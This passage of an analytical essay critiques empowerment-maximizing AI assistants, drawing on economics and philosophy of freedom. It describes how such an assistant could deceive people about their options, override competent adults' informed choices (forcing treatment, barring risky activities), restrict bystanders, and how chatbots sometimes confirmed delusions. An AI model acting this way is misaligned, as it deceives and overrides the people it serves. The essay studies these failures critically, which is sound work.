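- **Exercise.** Mariana Carrera, Heather Royer and colleagues offered gym members contracts that committed them to going more often, and also contracts that committed them to going less often. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), they report that about half of those who accepted the first kind also accepted the second. Many of these people can't have had a clear idea of what they were binding themselves to do. Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering the contracts left people worse off on average, even though they exercised more.

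These results don't support an assistant that encourages every commitment. John's savers and many of the gym members might have done better with someone to talk them out of committing. But an assistant that maximizes empowerment would tend to discourage a smoker about to quit as readily as a saver about to default, because it considers the options they would give up and not whether the commitment would work.

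People can also be too reluctant to let options go. In *Keeping Doors Open* (2004), Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely had participants play a computer game with three doors. Each door led to a room where every click earned a small, varying amount of money. The rooms paid the same on average, and players had a limited number of clicks, so any click used to change rooms was wasted. In one version, a door shrank while the player was elsewhere and vanished if they stayed away too long.

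Players in that version changed rooms much more often to keep the doors from vanishing, and Ariely later put the cost at about 15% of their earnings. They kept doing this when they had more practice or knew more about what the rooms paid, and even when they could bring a vanished door back with a click. This suggests that they disliked losing a door more than they valued being able to use it. In *Aversion to Option Loss in a Restless Bandit Task* (2018), Danielle Navarro, Peter Tran and Nicole Baz found a similar reluctance to lose options in a task where some of the payoffs changed over time, so keeping an option made more sense.

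An assistant could have helped Shin and Ariely's players by holding the doors open itself, which would have saved them clicks. It could also have told them that the other doors weren't worth the trouble. Maximizing empowerment gives the assistant a reason to hold the doors open, but not to tell the players they can let the doors close.

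## What if the options it counts are worthless to the person?

Every door in Shin and Ariely's game led to at least some money. The doors would have added just as much to a player's empowerment if they had led to empty rooms.

Suppose an assistant can take a sick person to one of two places, and the person is too ill to get from one to the other alone. The first is a room with six two-position switches that control nothing anyone cares about. The person can set the switches in 64 different patterns, which gives 6 bits of empowerment. The second is a clinic where the person can accept or refuse treatment, which gives only 1 bit, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment takes the person to the room with the switches.

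The calculation is correct to count the 64 patterns separately, since they are easy to distinguish. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues picture empowerment as the size of the set of futures that a person's actions can produce. That size depends on how much the probabilities of later states differ from one action to another. By that standard, if two actions each lead to a guaranteed future, those futures are equally far apart whether they differ in the position of one switch or in whether the person is alive.

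### What the state records

The assistant's choice changes if the designer describes the world differently.

| What the state records | Switch room | Clinic | Where the assistant takes the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each switch, and whether the person had the treatment | 6 bits | 1 bit | Switch room |
| Whether any switch is on, and whether the person had the treatment | 1 bit | 1 bit | Either |
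| Only whether the person had the treatment | 0 | 1 bit | Clinic |

The building, the illness and the person are the same in all three rows. The designer decides what counts as power by choosing the variables, and leaving out the switches amounts to judging that they don't matter.

The four-door example from Du and colleagues involves a judgement of this kind. Door D adds nothing to the person's empowerment because it leads to the same place as door C. If the state also included which door the person had used, D would add a third outcome and raise their empowerment from 1 bit to 1.58 bits.

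Recording everything wouldn't make the description neutral, because trivial details would outweigh the important ones. A person who can arrange ten books on a shelf in any order has 21.8 bits of empowerment from the books alone. If an assistant works from camera images instead of a list of variables, the camera's resolution and the assistant's training determine which details count, and the result may be hard to check.

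### How useless options raise the score

An assistant may keep a person near useless options, particularly if it looks only a few steps ahead. Suppose the clinic is ten steps down a corridor from the switches, and the person can now walk. An assistant that looks six steps ahead scores the switch room at 6 bits and the clinic at about 1, so it gets a higher score by keeping the person near the switches. If it looks 20 steps ahead, the person has time to use both places from either starting point, so the two score about the same.

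A longer horizon is less help to someone who can't walk, though it might still favour the clinic if treatment would let the person do more later. For example, if a recovered patient could travel to any of 100 places, the clinic would offer 101 outcomes, or 6.66 bits, which is more than the switches offer. But adding a seventh switch would rank the switches above the clinic again.

Even the person's death might not lower the switch room's score. Suppose the assistant measures how much the person can affect the state of the world a year from now, and the switches stay where the person leaves them. The switch room then scores 6 bits even if the untreated illness kills the person within a month. An assistant that adds up empowerment over time would at least count the loss, since a dead person can't influence anything further.

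An assistant can also raise the score without moving anyone, by giving the person more trivial things to control. Noise strengthens this incentive, because trivial controls often work every time and important ones often don't. Suppose a medicine raises the chance of recovery from 25% to 75%. If the state records only whether the person recovers, the choice to take the medicine adds 0.19 bits, while a reliable light switch adds 1 bit. An assistant that could provide only one of them would provide the light switch. If the state instead records whether the person took the medicine, the choice adds 1 bit, but the choice to take a sugar pill would add just as much.

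A longer horizon can reduce the credit for trivial influence that doesn't last. If a cleaner turns off all the switches every night, flipping one in the afternoon has no effect the next day, so it counts for little when the horizon is several days. Trivial influence that lasts, such as carving initials into a desk, would still count.

The coding assistant built by Ellis and colleagues could have a similar problem, because it treats the program's text as the state. If a programmer is equally likely to give a variable any of eight names, the choice carries 3 bits, although the program runs the same whichever name they pick. If they would choose one of two algorithms 90% of the time, that choice carries only 0.47 bits, although it may determine whether the program works. If each choice came up separately, an assistant with the 80% threshold that Ellis and colleagues used in their simulations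 would leave the variable's name to the programmer and write the algorithm itself.

The third problem is that a crude estimate of empowerment can overstate people's influence. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy, the variance of the final states, assumes that noise is equally strong everywhere and weak compared with the person's influence. When noise differs from place to place, the proxy gives noisier places higher scores. For example, a hall where chance decides which room the person enters scores as highly as one where the person chooses.

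If the state includes wind speed, the proxy also scores a gusty place higher than a calm one, even though the person can't control the wind in either. The choice of units affects the proxy too, because recording one distance in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000. Exact empowerment doesn't have these faults, because wind that blows regardless of what the person does adds nothing to it, and changing the units doesn't make outcomes easier to tell apart.

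Du and colleagues supported the proxy by comparing it with known values of empowerment for a simulated pendulum. Both were highest when the pendulum was upright. This was a fairly easy test, because chance affects a pendulum equally in every position. They also found that errors in the proxy occasionally led the robot on their grid to block the person's goal, and the proxy later scored poorly in Overcooked. A better estimate of empowerment would avoid these errors, but an assistant with a perfect estimate would still take the sick person to the switches.

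### Measuring freedom of choice

Economists met the same difficulty when they tried to measure how much freedom a menu of options gives a person. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms:

- Any two menus with one item each offer the same freedom, whatever the items are.
- A menu with two items offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
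- Adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom, and neither does removing an item they share.

Each sounds reasonable, but they proved that anyone who accepts all three and ranks menus consistently must rank them by how many items they contain. They themselves called this rule a "naive principle".

By the first axiom, fish alone offers as much freedom as soup alone. Adding steak to both shows that fish and steak offer as much as soup and steak. Steak alone also offers as much as salad alone, and adding soup to both shows that soup and steak offer as much as soup and salad. So fish and steak offer as much as soup and salad, and the same steps work for any two menus of equal size. By the second axiom, fish and steak offer more freedom than fish alone, and adding soup to both shows that a menu of three offers more than a menu of two.

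When every choice reliably produces a different outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of items on the menu, so it too ranks menus by size. A designer who uses empowerment as a reward therefore accepts the three axioms, at least for reliable choices.

The first axiom is the main reason these rankings count items. In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, Foster (2010) weakened the other two to require only that an extra item never reduces freedom and that adding the same item to two menus never reverses their order. The only rankings left were those that count items up to some limit. With a limit of three, a menu of 30 items offers no more freedom than a menu of three. Foster thinks it is reasonable to count if we know nothing about the options except that they are different. But if we know what the person prefers, defenders of the first axiom have to explain why we should ignore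 those preferences.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that three terrible options don't give a person as much freedom as three good ones. Empowerment is 1.58 bits in both cases. One could reply that the number of options measures how much freedom a person has, not how much good it does them, a distinction Sen himself makes in *Freedom of Choice* (1987). That distinction may justify counting options to measure freedom, but it doesn't justify an assistant treating a higher count as a benefit to the person.

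Sen doesn't think only the best option matters, either. He criticizes standard economics for treating a consumer as no worse off when they lose every option except the one they would have chosen. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* (Gustafsson 2019) discusses an example in which one person starves because they have no food and another because they are fasting for religious reasons. Sen considers the second person better off, because they could have eaten.

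### Weighing options by value or variety

One way to answer Sen's objection is to weight each option by its value. Foster suggests adding up the weights instead of counting the options. If treatment has a weight of 1, going without it has a weight of 0, and each pattern of switches has a weight of 0.01, the clinic scores 1 and the switch room scores 0.64. This correctly ranks the clinic higher, but a seventh switch would double the number of patterns and raise the switch room's score to 1.28. Small weights can add up to a large total, so a worthless option must have a weight of exactly zero.

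Foster also describes rules that treat quality and quantity separately. A rule that compares the best item on each menu, and counts items only to break ties, picks the clinic. If a rule counts items first, it picks the switches. A more cautious rule ranks one menu above another only if the first does at least as well on both quality and quantity, so here it ranks neither menu above the other.

Another approach leaves out options that no reasonable person would choose. Gustafsson quotes Sen's example of a buyer who is offered a second car much like the first but with a defective gearbox, which gives the buyer no better opportunity. Sen applies this even to an extra option that is as good as the best existing one, so all but one of the 64 patterns of switches would add nothing. But this approach would still count three terrible options if reasonable people could disagree about which is the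 least bad. Handling that case takes something like the philosopher Joseph Raz's requirement, which Gustafsson also mentions, that the options be good enough.

Other writers give more weight to varied options, since a red car and a blue car seem to offer less choice than a red car and a train. Taken literally, this makes the sick person's problem worse, because having all six switches on differs from having them all off in six recorded variables, while being treated differs from being untreated in only one. A measure could count only important differences, but *Ian Carter’s non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity*, a critique of Carter's attempt to measure freedom without judging what the options are worth, argues that deciding which differences are significant already involves values. The designer makes the same decision when choosing which variables to put in the state.

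Gustafsson concludes that having a choice isn't valuable for its own sake. Suppose a person could buy insurance, go without it or get it free, and any rational person would prefer to get it free. If choice has value in itself, being able to choose between buying and going without should be better, as far as choice is concerned, than being forced to buy. Adding the free policy can't make the choice worse. But the free policy makes the other two options pointless, so having all three should be no better than being forced to take the free one. And being forced to take free insurance involves no more choice than being forced to buy it. Together, these last three judgements imply that choosing between buying and going without is no better than being forced to buy, which contradicts the first.

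Someone who values choice for its own sake could reply that even pointless options have some value. But the usual argument for empowering people is that choice often helps them get better outcomes, which Gustafsson accepts. By that argument, options that lead to nothing the person wants are worth nothing.

All these repairs except unweighted variety need some information about what is worth having, but perhaps not much. Knowing that hardly anyone cares about the switches is much easier than working out what a particular patient wants, and it is enough to send the patient to the clinic.

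### Can a person's behaviour reveal which options matter?

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues claim that effective empowerment helps people reach "the desired states, not all states", because it depends on what they actually do. If people ignore options they don't care about, those options add nothing to the score.

How well this works depends on what the sick person would do in each place.

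| What the person would do | Switch room | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the switches; accept treatment 90% of the time | 0 | 0.47 bits |
| Ignore the switches; always accept treatment | 0 | 0 |
| Play with the switches at random; accept treatment 90% of the time | 6 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Play with the switches at random; always accept treatment | 6 bits | 0 |

The defence works in the first row, where the assistant chooses the clinic because the person never touches the switches. In the second row, the assistant has no reason to prefer either place, although this person is even more certain to want treatment. In the last two rows, it chooses the switches. Those rows are plausible because someone stuck in a room with nothing else to do may well play with the switches.

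Effective empowerment therefore excludes options that people never use, but it still counts those they use idly. It also measures how unpredictably people use an option, not how much they care about the result. A person might change television channels 50 times in an evening but decide only once in ten years whether to have surgery. If each channel change carries 2 bits, the evening contributes 100 bits before discounting, while the surgery decision contributes at most 1 bit.

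Myers and colleagues present it as an advantage that their measure is well defined for any behaviour, whatever the person is trying to achieve. But this also means that idle behaviour can score as highly as purposeful behaviour. The claim about desired states needs the further assumption that people mostly vary their actions to get different things they want.

### Fun and relief from suffering

Jacob Cannell argues in his 2022 essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that even curiosity and fun can be derived from empowerment. If he is right, an assistant that maximizes empowerment would not neglect them for long.

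Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that this could mean two things. One is that evolution gave people a desire for fun because playful ancestors ended up with more influence over their surroundings, which Byrnes did not dispute. The other is that people want fun only because it will empower them, which he thought was false. Children and animals play long before they could know that playing will be useful. He argued that people want to have fun and not to suffer as ends in themselves, so an AI that maximized their empowerment would pursue something different from what they want.

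Cannell answered that he mostly meant that evolution gave people simpler drives that approximate empowerment, because empowerment itself is too complex to calculate. This seems to concede Byrnes's point, because a drive can have evolved for one reason and matter to the person for another. People evolved to enjoy sweet food because sugar gave their ancestors energy, but someone who enjoys a diet soda isn't making a mistake, even though it provides almost no energy.

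An assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment could overlook their pain. Suppose the person's illness is painful but doesn't limit what they can do, and treatment would only stop the pain. The treatment then wouldn't increase their empowerment. If the medicine also made them drowsy, it would reduce their empowerment, and the assistant would have a reason to keep it from them. Severe pain usually does limit what people can do, so the assistant would often have a reason to treat it, but only to restore the lost options.

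Maximizing empowerment can also conflict with enjoyment. Someone at a concert sits in the dark for two hours and has almost no effect on what happens. An assistant that maximized their empowerment would do better by its own measure if it gave them switches to flip instead, even if they had no use for the switches and wanted to hear the music.

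## Is it paternalistic to maximize someone's options?

The concert-goer could fairly complain that nobody asked whether they wanted switches. Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. A friend who hides someone's cigarettes is acting paternalistically if the aim is to protect that person's health, but not if the friend wants to smoke them.

Philosophers usually distinguish *soft* paternalism, which overrides only choices made in ignorance or without real control, from *hard* paternalism, which also overrides the informed choices of competent adults. Grabbing a cup from someone who doesn't know it contains poison is soft paternalism, while taking cigarettes from an adult who knows the risks is hard paternalism.

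Empowerment is attractive partly because it seems to avoid the need to infer a person's goals. An assistant that infers goals has to interpret what a person says and does, and it may "correct" their choices to fit what it thinks they really want. *Questions about Value Lock-in, Paternalism, and Empowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explores ways of "un-asking" the question of what people value, so that an assistant could help without taking a strong position on what is good for them. Its main candidate is increasing people's options.

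The person also remains the one who acts. In the hallway example from Du and colleagues, the robot clears away the heavy objects and the person decides where to walk. This fits an old argument against paternalism, that people know their own goals and tastes best because they have the best access to their own minds. *Why Libertarians Should Take Paternalism Seriously* traces this argument back at least to John Stuart Mill.

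The essay on un-asking admits that the idea is "kind of paradoxical", because protecting meaningful choice requires some view of which choices are meaningful. An assistant that maximizes options also acts on a view, that having more options is better for people. It applies this view even to a recovering alcoholic who has asked friends to keep whisky out of the house.

*Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes two standards a paternalist might use. An internal standard comes from the person's own outlook, including what their "true" or "ideal" self would want, while an external standard comes wholly from outside it. An assistant uses an internal standard if it pours away the whisky because the man wants to stay sober, and an external one if it puts the bottle back because that gives him one more thing to drink.

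Much of what an empowering assistant does is harmless by either standard. If it opens a second door, for example, the person can usually ignore that door. The charge of paternalism becomes serious when the assistant prevents or undoes a choice to preserve options, such as by carrying people out of the rooms they chose. The formulas give a bit of empowerment gained by opening a door the same value as a bit saved by stopping someone from walking through one.

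### A fence, a drug and a wish to die

In an online argument about this that followed Cannell's essay on empowerment, one reader pointed out that people often accept restrictions for safety. They put up fences to keep people from falling down stairs, limit the sale of dangerous drugs and design electrical sockets without exposed wires. Cannell replied that such restrictions can be empowering, because death and disability take away so much of a person's influence. Addiction does too, so someone who commits in advance to avoiding a drug may gain influence overall.

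The reader answered that this works only if the assistant expects people to make mistakes, since a perfectly rational person would avoid the stairs even if there were no fence. The assistant would therefore need a model of human irrationality, which the reader thought was most of the difficulty of aligning AI with people. Cannell disagreed. He thought that when a child doesn't understand what the fence is for, the assistant should calculate the child's empowerment using its own, better understanding of the world, which would let it recognize when a fence prevents a death.

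Under the standard formulas, a safety fence can lower a child's empowerment. Suppose a child on an upstairs landing can go into any of four rooms or fall down the stairs. The child's one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, without a fence and 2 bits with one. A fence that only removes the fall can never raise this number, because empowerment is a maximum, and an extra action can't lower it.

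The fence helps only if the assistant adds up empowerment over time and expects the child to fall. Suppose a fall would permanently end the child's influence, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

| Chance that the child falls at each step | Total without a fence | Total with a fence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 232 bits | 200 bits |
| 0.1% | 211 bits | 200 bits |
| 1% | 117 bits | 200 bits |

The assistant puts up the fence if it expects the child to fall more often than about once in 600 steps. With γ at 0.9, the threshold is about once in 56 steps. The assistant needs to predict the child's mistakes as well as have an accurate picture of the stairs. If it assumed the child would never make a mistake, it would take the fence down.

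Adults take some risks on purpose and others by mistake, but the calculation doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose a climber would have 2 bits of empowerment at every later step, which gives a discounted total of about 200 bits when γ is 0.99. A climb with a 1% chance of death lowers the expected total by about 2 bits, while having the option to climb adds at most 1 bit. Unless climbing leads to other options later, the assistant will keep the climber at home, however much the climber loves mountains.

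The hardest case in the discussion was a person who wants to die. The commenter JenniferRM raised it, and another commenter called it the best illustration of how empowerment can conflict with what people want. Cannell agreed that an empowering AI would prevent suicide but considered this an advantage, because he expected any AI that truly served people's values to do the same.

Cannell imagined a happy man called Bob who becomes suicidal because a cosmic ray gives him a benign brain tumour. Before the tumour, Bob would have wanted someone to intervene, and once he had it he would probably accept a cure. Cannell added that suffering causes suicidal thinking, and that nearly everyone would choose to end their suffering without dying if they believed they could.

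These are good reasons to help Bob, but neither his wishes nor his suffering counts towards his empowerment. An assistant that maximized his empowerment would protect him only to preserve his influence. For the same reason, it would oppose a person's wish to stop treatment in the last weeks of a painful, incurable illness.

An essay from the Prindle Institute discusses a patient who refuses life-saving dialysis and a healthcare team that seeks a court order to force it on her. According to the essay, it is more important to ask whether the doctors have a right to treat her against her will than whether she is entitled to refuse, so the burden of justification falls on the doctors.

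An assistant that maximizes empowerment compares how much influence she would have under each option, without placing the burden on either side. If it respects her refusal, her choice makes a difference once, which is worth at most 1 bit. If it forces the treatment, she loses that bit but regains whatever influence she has during the rest of her life. Forcing the treatment therefore scores higher whenever that later influence adds up to more than 1 bit. Explaining her reasons can't change the result, because the formula doesn't include them.

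### Whose understanding of the world?

To calculate empowerment, the assistant needs a list of the person's possible actions and a prediction of what each would lead to. Cannell's reply about the child requires the designer to choose whether these come from the assistant's understanding of the world or the person's. Cannell favours the assistant's. The essay on un-asking treats empowerment as subjective, meaning that it depends on the actions people think they have and the futures they can imagine.

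If empowerment is measured by what the person believes they can do, an assistant maximizing it has a reason to deceive them. *Questions about Value Lock-in, Paternalism, and Empowerment* gives the example of a person in a room with a lever and a closed door. If the assistant convinces them that the lever opens the door, they see two possible outcomes instead of one, so their measured empowerment rises by 1 bit even if the belief is false. The essay suggests that an assistant caught lying would lose the person's trust, and with it the ability to empower them later, but this protects people mainly from lies they can check.

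Using the assistant's understanding to measure empowerment means the assistant isn't rewarded for giving the person false hope, but it also gives no weight to the person's own judgement. Mill discussed a similar conflict in *On Liberty* (1859), where someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them. Mill thought a bystander could pull them back without really infringing their liberty, because they don't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, he thought the bystander should warn them and let them decide.

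An assistant that relied on its own understanding would prefer to warn the person if it was sure the warning would work, because the bridge would remain an option. If it expected the person to cross anyway, and thought the risk was high enough, it would close the bridge. An adult who argued back would make the assistant more likely to close it, because the assistant would take the argument as evidence that they were going to cross.

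| Situation | Using the person's understanding | Using the assistant's understanding |
|---|---|---|
| A child doesn't know that the stairs are dangerous | No fence | A fence, if the assistant expects a fall |
| An adult thinks the bridge is safe and the assistant thinks it will collapse | Bridge stays open | Bridge closed |
| An adult agrees that the bridge is very dangerous and wants to cross anyway | Bridge closed | Bridge closed |

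The last row assumes that the assistant adds up empowerment over time and expects the person to cross. Using the person's understanding protects an adult who disagrees about the facts, but not one who accepts them and thinks the risk is worth taking. The climber therefore stays at home in either case.

Defenders of paternalism usually justify it by appealing to the person's own goals. Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* that people choose so irrationally that they often undermine their own goals, and that governments could sometimes serve those goals better by stopping them. The blog post *Brief thoughts on justifications for paternalism* lists some possible grounds for overriding a choice. The person may be wrong about the consequences, the choice may make them worse off by their own standards, or it may not reflect their "true" preferences, as with an addict.

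An assistant that maximizes empowerment can recognize when a person is mistaken about the consequences of a choice, but it could use the other grounds only if it knew what the person wants. It can act on the conclusion that people sometimes need protection from themselves, but not for the reason Conly gives.

Both ways of calculating empowerment can also miss interference with how a person thinks. LSE's *Identity Threat* compares ways Tina might keep Ursula from enrolling at a school called Middling. Tina could make it harder for Ursula to enrol, make Middling look less attractive, or keep Ursula from taking Middling seriously at all. The essay says Ursula has more reason to resent the second than the first, and the most reason to resent the third.

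Suppose Ursula can choose among three schools, which gives her 1.58 bits of empowerment. If the assistant calculates this from its own understanding, the number falls only when there is an obstacle to enrolling, because talk alone leaves all three schools open to her. If it uses Ursula's understanding and counts only the schools she considers, the number also falls to 1 bit when she stops considering Middling. But neither calculation shows that Tina has made Middling look worse than it is.

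### Free not to be free

Mill rejected most interference with adults for their own good, but he made an exception for people who sell themselves into slavery. He argued that we let people decide about their own lives out of respect for their liberty, and that someone who sells themselves into slavery gives up that liberty in a single act. He wrote that the principle of freedom can't require that a person be "free not to be free".

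This argument is narrower than a case for maximizing empowerment. Mill saw that his reasoning could apply to much more than slavery, and noted that ordinary life constantly requires people to accept limits on their freedom. Slavery is a special case because it leaves the person no freedom to respect. An empowerment objective has no such threshold, so a mortgage, a marriage and slavery all count as losses that differ only in size, except where they lead to new options.

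Mill was also defending the law's refusal to enforce the contract. If the law treats the contract as void, the person can keep working for the master and can leave at any time, which is different from being dragged away. In the earlier example of the hall with four locking doors, the assistant would do the equivalent by propping open the door of the room the person has chosen. The person can then stay and still collect all 9 points, but can also go back to the hall.

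With γ at 0.9, the assistant also scores higher by propping the door open. It gets 2 bits for the choice of room and 1 bit at every later step for the choice between staying and leaving, for a discounted total of 11 bits, compared with 10.5 for carrying the person back each time. But if the hall has eight doors, propping the door open scores 12 bits and carrying the person back scores 15.8. So the assistant respects the person's choice in the smaller hall only because doing so happens to score higher there.

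### Parents and open futures

Myers and colleagues compare an empowering assistant to a parent. The comparison is natural because parents prepare children for adult lives whose goals nobody yet knows. It also brings in a debate about how many options a parent should keep open, and for how long.

Joel Feinberg defended keeping children's options open in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). He described "rights-in-trust", which children can't yet exercise but which parents can violate in advance by closing off important choices. One of his main examples was a US Supreme Court case in which Amish parents won the right to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. He argued that an education that prepares a child for only one way of life makes the others unavailable before the child is old enough to choose.

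Feinberg's argument supports an assistant that preserves options for someone who can't yet decide, such as a child or an unconscious patient. But a child's options are held in trust only until the child grows up. The adult may then join the Amish, have six children or give away all their money. An assistant that maximizes empowerment is like a trustee who never hands over the property, because it keeps guarding a competent adult's options as if that adult still couldn't decide.

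In *The Child's Right to an Open Future?* (2003), Claudia Mills objected that parents can't keep every future open and that children would be no better off if they could. Time spent on one pursuit can't be spent on another. A child who practises the violin for three hours a day gives up most of the chance to become a gymnast, and a child who spends ten minutes a day on each of 18 activities will probably not become good at any of them. Some ways of life, such as growing up within a religion, also make sense mainly to those who have lived them.

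A parent who measured empowerment would face the same conflict between breadth and depth. As with medical training, the violin might score higher over a longer horizon, but only because of the options the skill brought, not because of a happy childhood or the family's shared love of music.

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an autonomous life requires an adequate range of options, not the largest possible number. He imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food to survive. The man can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear, but none of these choices matters much. Raz also imagined a woman on an island who is constantly hunted by a fierce animal. All her choices matter enormously, but she can never think about anything except staying alive.

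The man's small movements, like the patterns of switches, could give him a high empowerment score, but in Raz's view, more of them wouldn't help the man. A parent who followed Raz would try to give a child several worthwhile lives to choose from, and wouldn't worry about losing one more option if enough good ones remained. The same rule would let an assistant leave a person in peace after they made a commitment, as long as they still had an adequate range of options.

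Like the other ways of weighing options, this one requires someone to decide which options are worthwhile, but it also requires deciding how many are enough. Raz accepted this because he thought autonomy was valuable only when used to pursue good things.

### When people like being told what to do

A different worry is that people may approve of an assistant that takes decisions away from them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain work. The conversations took place over about a week in December 2025. The researchers use the word "disempowerment", but they didn't use the information measure.

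They consider a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't match their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so they mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, a conversation's potential to lead to any of these outcomes. This definition concerns how people act within their circumstances, so someone with high empowerment can still be disempowered in this sense, and someone with low empowerment can avoid it.

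| Person | Empowerment | Disempowered in Sharma and colleagues' sense? |
|---|---|---|
| A prisoner who sees their situation clearly and acts on their own values | Low | No |
| A millionaire who acts on a delusion that a chatbot confirmed | High | Yes |
| Someone who knowingly chose a locked room and is glad to be there | 0 | No |

Severe potential to distort a person's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion, was the most common severe case but still rare, appearing in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe potential to distort value judgements and severe potential to distort actions were rarer, each appearing in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

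These rates are rough because a version of Claude did the rating. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this is a loose test, since a rater who always answered "mild" would fail it only on severe cases.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. This held for beliefs, value judgements and actions. Users often asked for the responses they got. Some had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them.

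Ratings were well below average, however, when the transcript showed that users had apparently already acted against their own values or judgement, often with signs of regret. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then said things like "it wasn't me". But when users appeared to have already adopted false beliefs, ratings stayed above average, probably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A system trained to win approval would therefore get little feedback about mistakes that people never notice.

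The ratings are limited evidence because they come from people who chose to give them, they apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't change the rate of such replies much. The model scored disempowering answers less favourably than the raw ratings would suggest, but it didn't reliably discourage them.

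An assistant that tries to keep people in charge can therefore become paternalistic. If a user asks what to write to an ex-partner and the assistant asks about the user's values instead of answering, it has refused a clear request because it thinks refusing is better for the user. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as harmful in itself, and they point out that adults sometimes choose to let others take charge. Asking for the user's consent is one of the responses they consider acceptable, and it seems the least paternalistic because the user can just say yes.

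Sharma and colleagues also make an exception for emergencies. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and they argue that immediate safety should then come before empowerment. Cannell tried to derive the protection of a suicidal person from empowerment itself, whereas they treat safety as a separate value that can override empowerment, so they don't have to claim that the person wants more options.

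People's own sense of control isn't a reliable guide either. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and home visits. These users most often reported feeling more able to shape their own lives. One business owner kept using her chatbot after it failed to produce an investor presentation it had said it would make, leaving her ten hours before the meeting. She felt that AI had raised her from 60% of her potential to more than 80%.

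Beacock and colleagues warn that such feelings may not come with any material or lasting gain. They recruited people who already used chatbots every day, so the study probably missed people who had tried one and felt less capable. Some users also had doubts. One man who valued AI's help with data analysis noticed that he wanted to ask a chatbot for a simple sum, and made himself do it in his head because he was afraid of "getting dumb".

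## Does empowering one person harm the people around them?

An assistant can increase one person's influence at other people's expense. This can also work against that person's own goals, because most people care about someone besides themselves. Suppose a man's robot clears a path for him by stacking boxes in front of his wife's study. His empowerment rises because he can reach more places. He would probably be dismayed, but the empowerment formula doesn't include her inconvenience or his concern for her.

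A robot that maximizes a man's empowerment can have a reason to restrict his wife's freedom. Suppose he sets a light switch on or off, and one time in ten she then flips it the other way. In communication theory, her flips are noise in the channel between his choice and the light, and they reduce his empowerment from 1 bit to 0.53 bits. The robot can restore the full bit by keeping her out of the room, even if both of them want her to be able to turn the light off.

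Shah, Polani and colleagues build a general method on this idea in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026). They treat each agent's actions as a signal to its own future and everyone else's actions as interference. In one simulation, an elastic tendon joins two motorized pendulums, and each pendulum acts to increase its control over its own angle. If one motor is much stronger, that pendulum tends to swing upright and hold the other down. If the motors are about equally strong, both pendulums can stand upright, though each usually has less empowerment than a dominant pendulum would.

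In another of their simulations, which is closer to assistance, 99 agents in a flock of 100 steer to increase one leader's control over its own direction. The 99 line up with one another, and the leader travels against them. Shah and colleagues describe the group as sacrificing its own freedom of direction for the leader's. These helpers give up only their own freedom, but a household robot could impose the same kind of sacrifice on people who never agreed to it.

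Empowering one person doesn't have to harm others. Salge, Glackin and Polani note in *Empowerment – an Introduction* that some shared environments resemble zero-sum games, while in others all agents can pursue their own empowerment and end up with a lot of it. A robot that clears a shared hallway helps everyone who uses it. How often an assistant harms others by empowering one person therefore depends on the environment and on what the assistant can do.

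### Measuring a bystander's loss

The most direct study of this question is *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, November 2025), in which an assistant serves one user while a bystander pursues goals of their own. The revised version, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, adds experiments and a theorem.

They compare a trained assistant with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, in the same environment with the same people. For each assistant, they add up the bystander's effective empowerment over time, discounting later steps. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if this total is lower than with the reference assistant. For example, if the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the bystander has 1 bit at every step instead of 1.5, the loss is 5 bits. Sharma and colleagues use "disempowerment" in a different sense.

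The definition covers some harms that a simpler test, such as checking which places a person can reach, would miss. If a robot carries a bystander from room to room on a fixed schedule, the bystander still gets to every room, but their actions no longer affect where they go, so their effective empowerment is zero.

Whether an assistant counts as harming a bystander also depends on what it is compared with. An assistant that acts at random sometimes moves a box out of the bystander's way by accident, so a trained assistant can count as harmful merely because it doesn't. A random assistant can also hinder the bystander, and a trained one that hinders them slightly less would count as harmless. Comparing the trained assistant with a random one therefore doesn't show whether the bystander would be better off if the user had no assistant.

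The theorem concerns actions that increase the user's empowerment and reduce the bystander's, compared with the reference assistant. If the trained assistant chooses such actions often enough that the bystander's losses outweigh any gains from its other actions, it disempowers the bystander overall. This result is little more than adding up gains and losses, and it doesn't predict how often an assistant will choose such actions.

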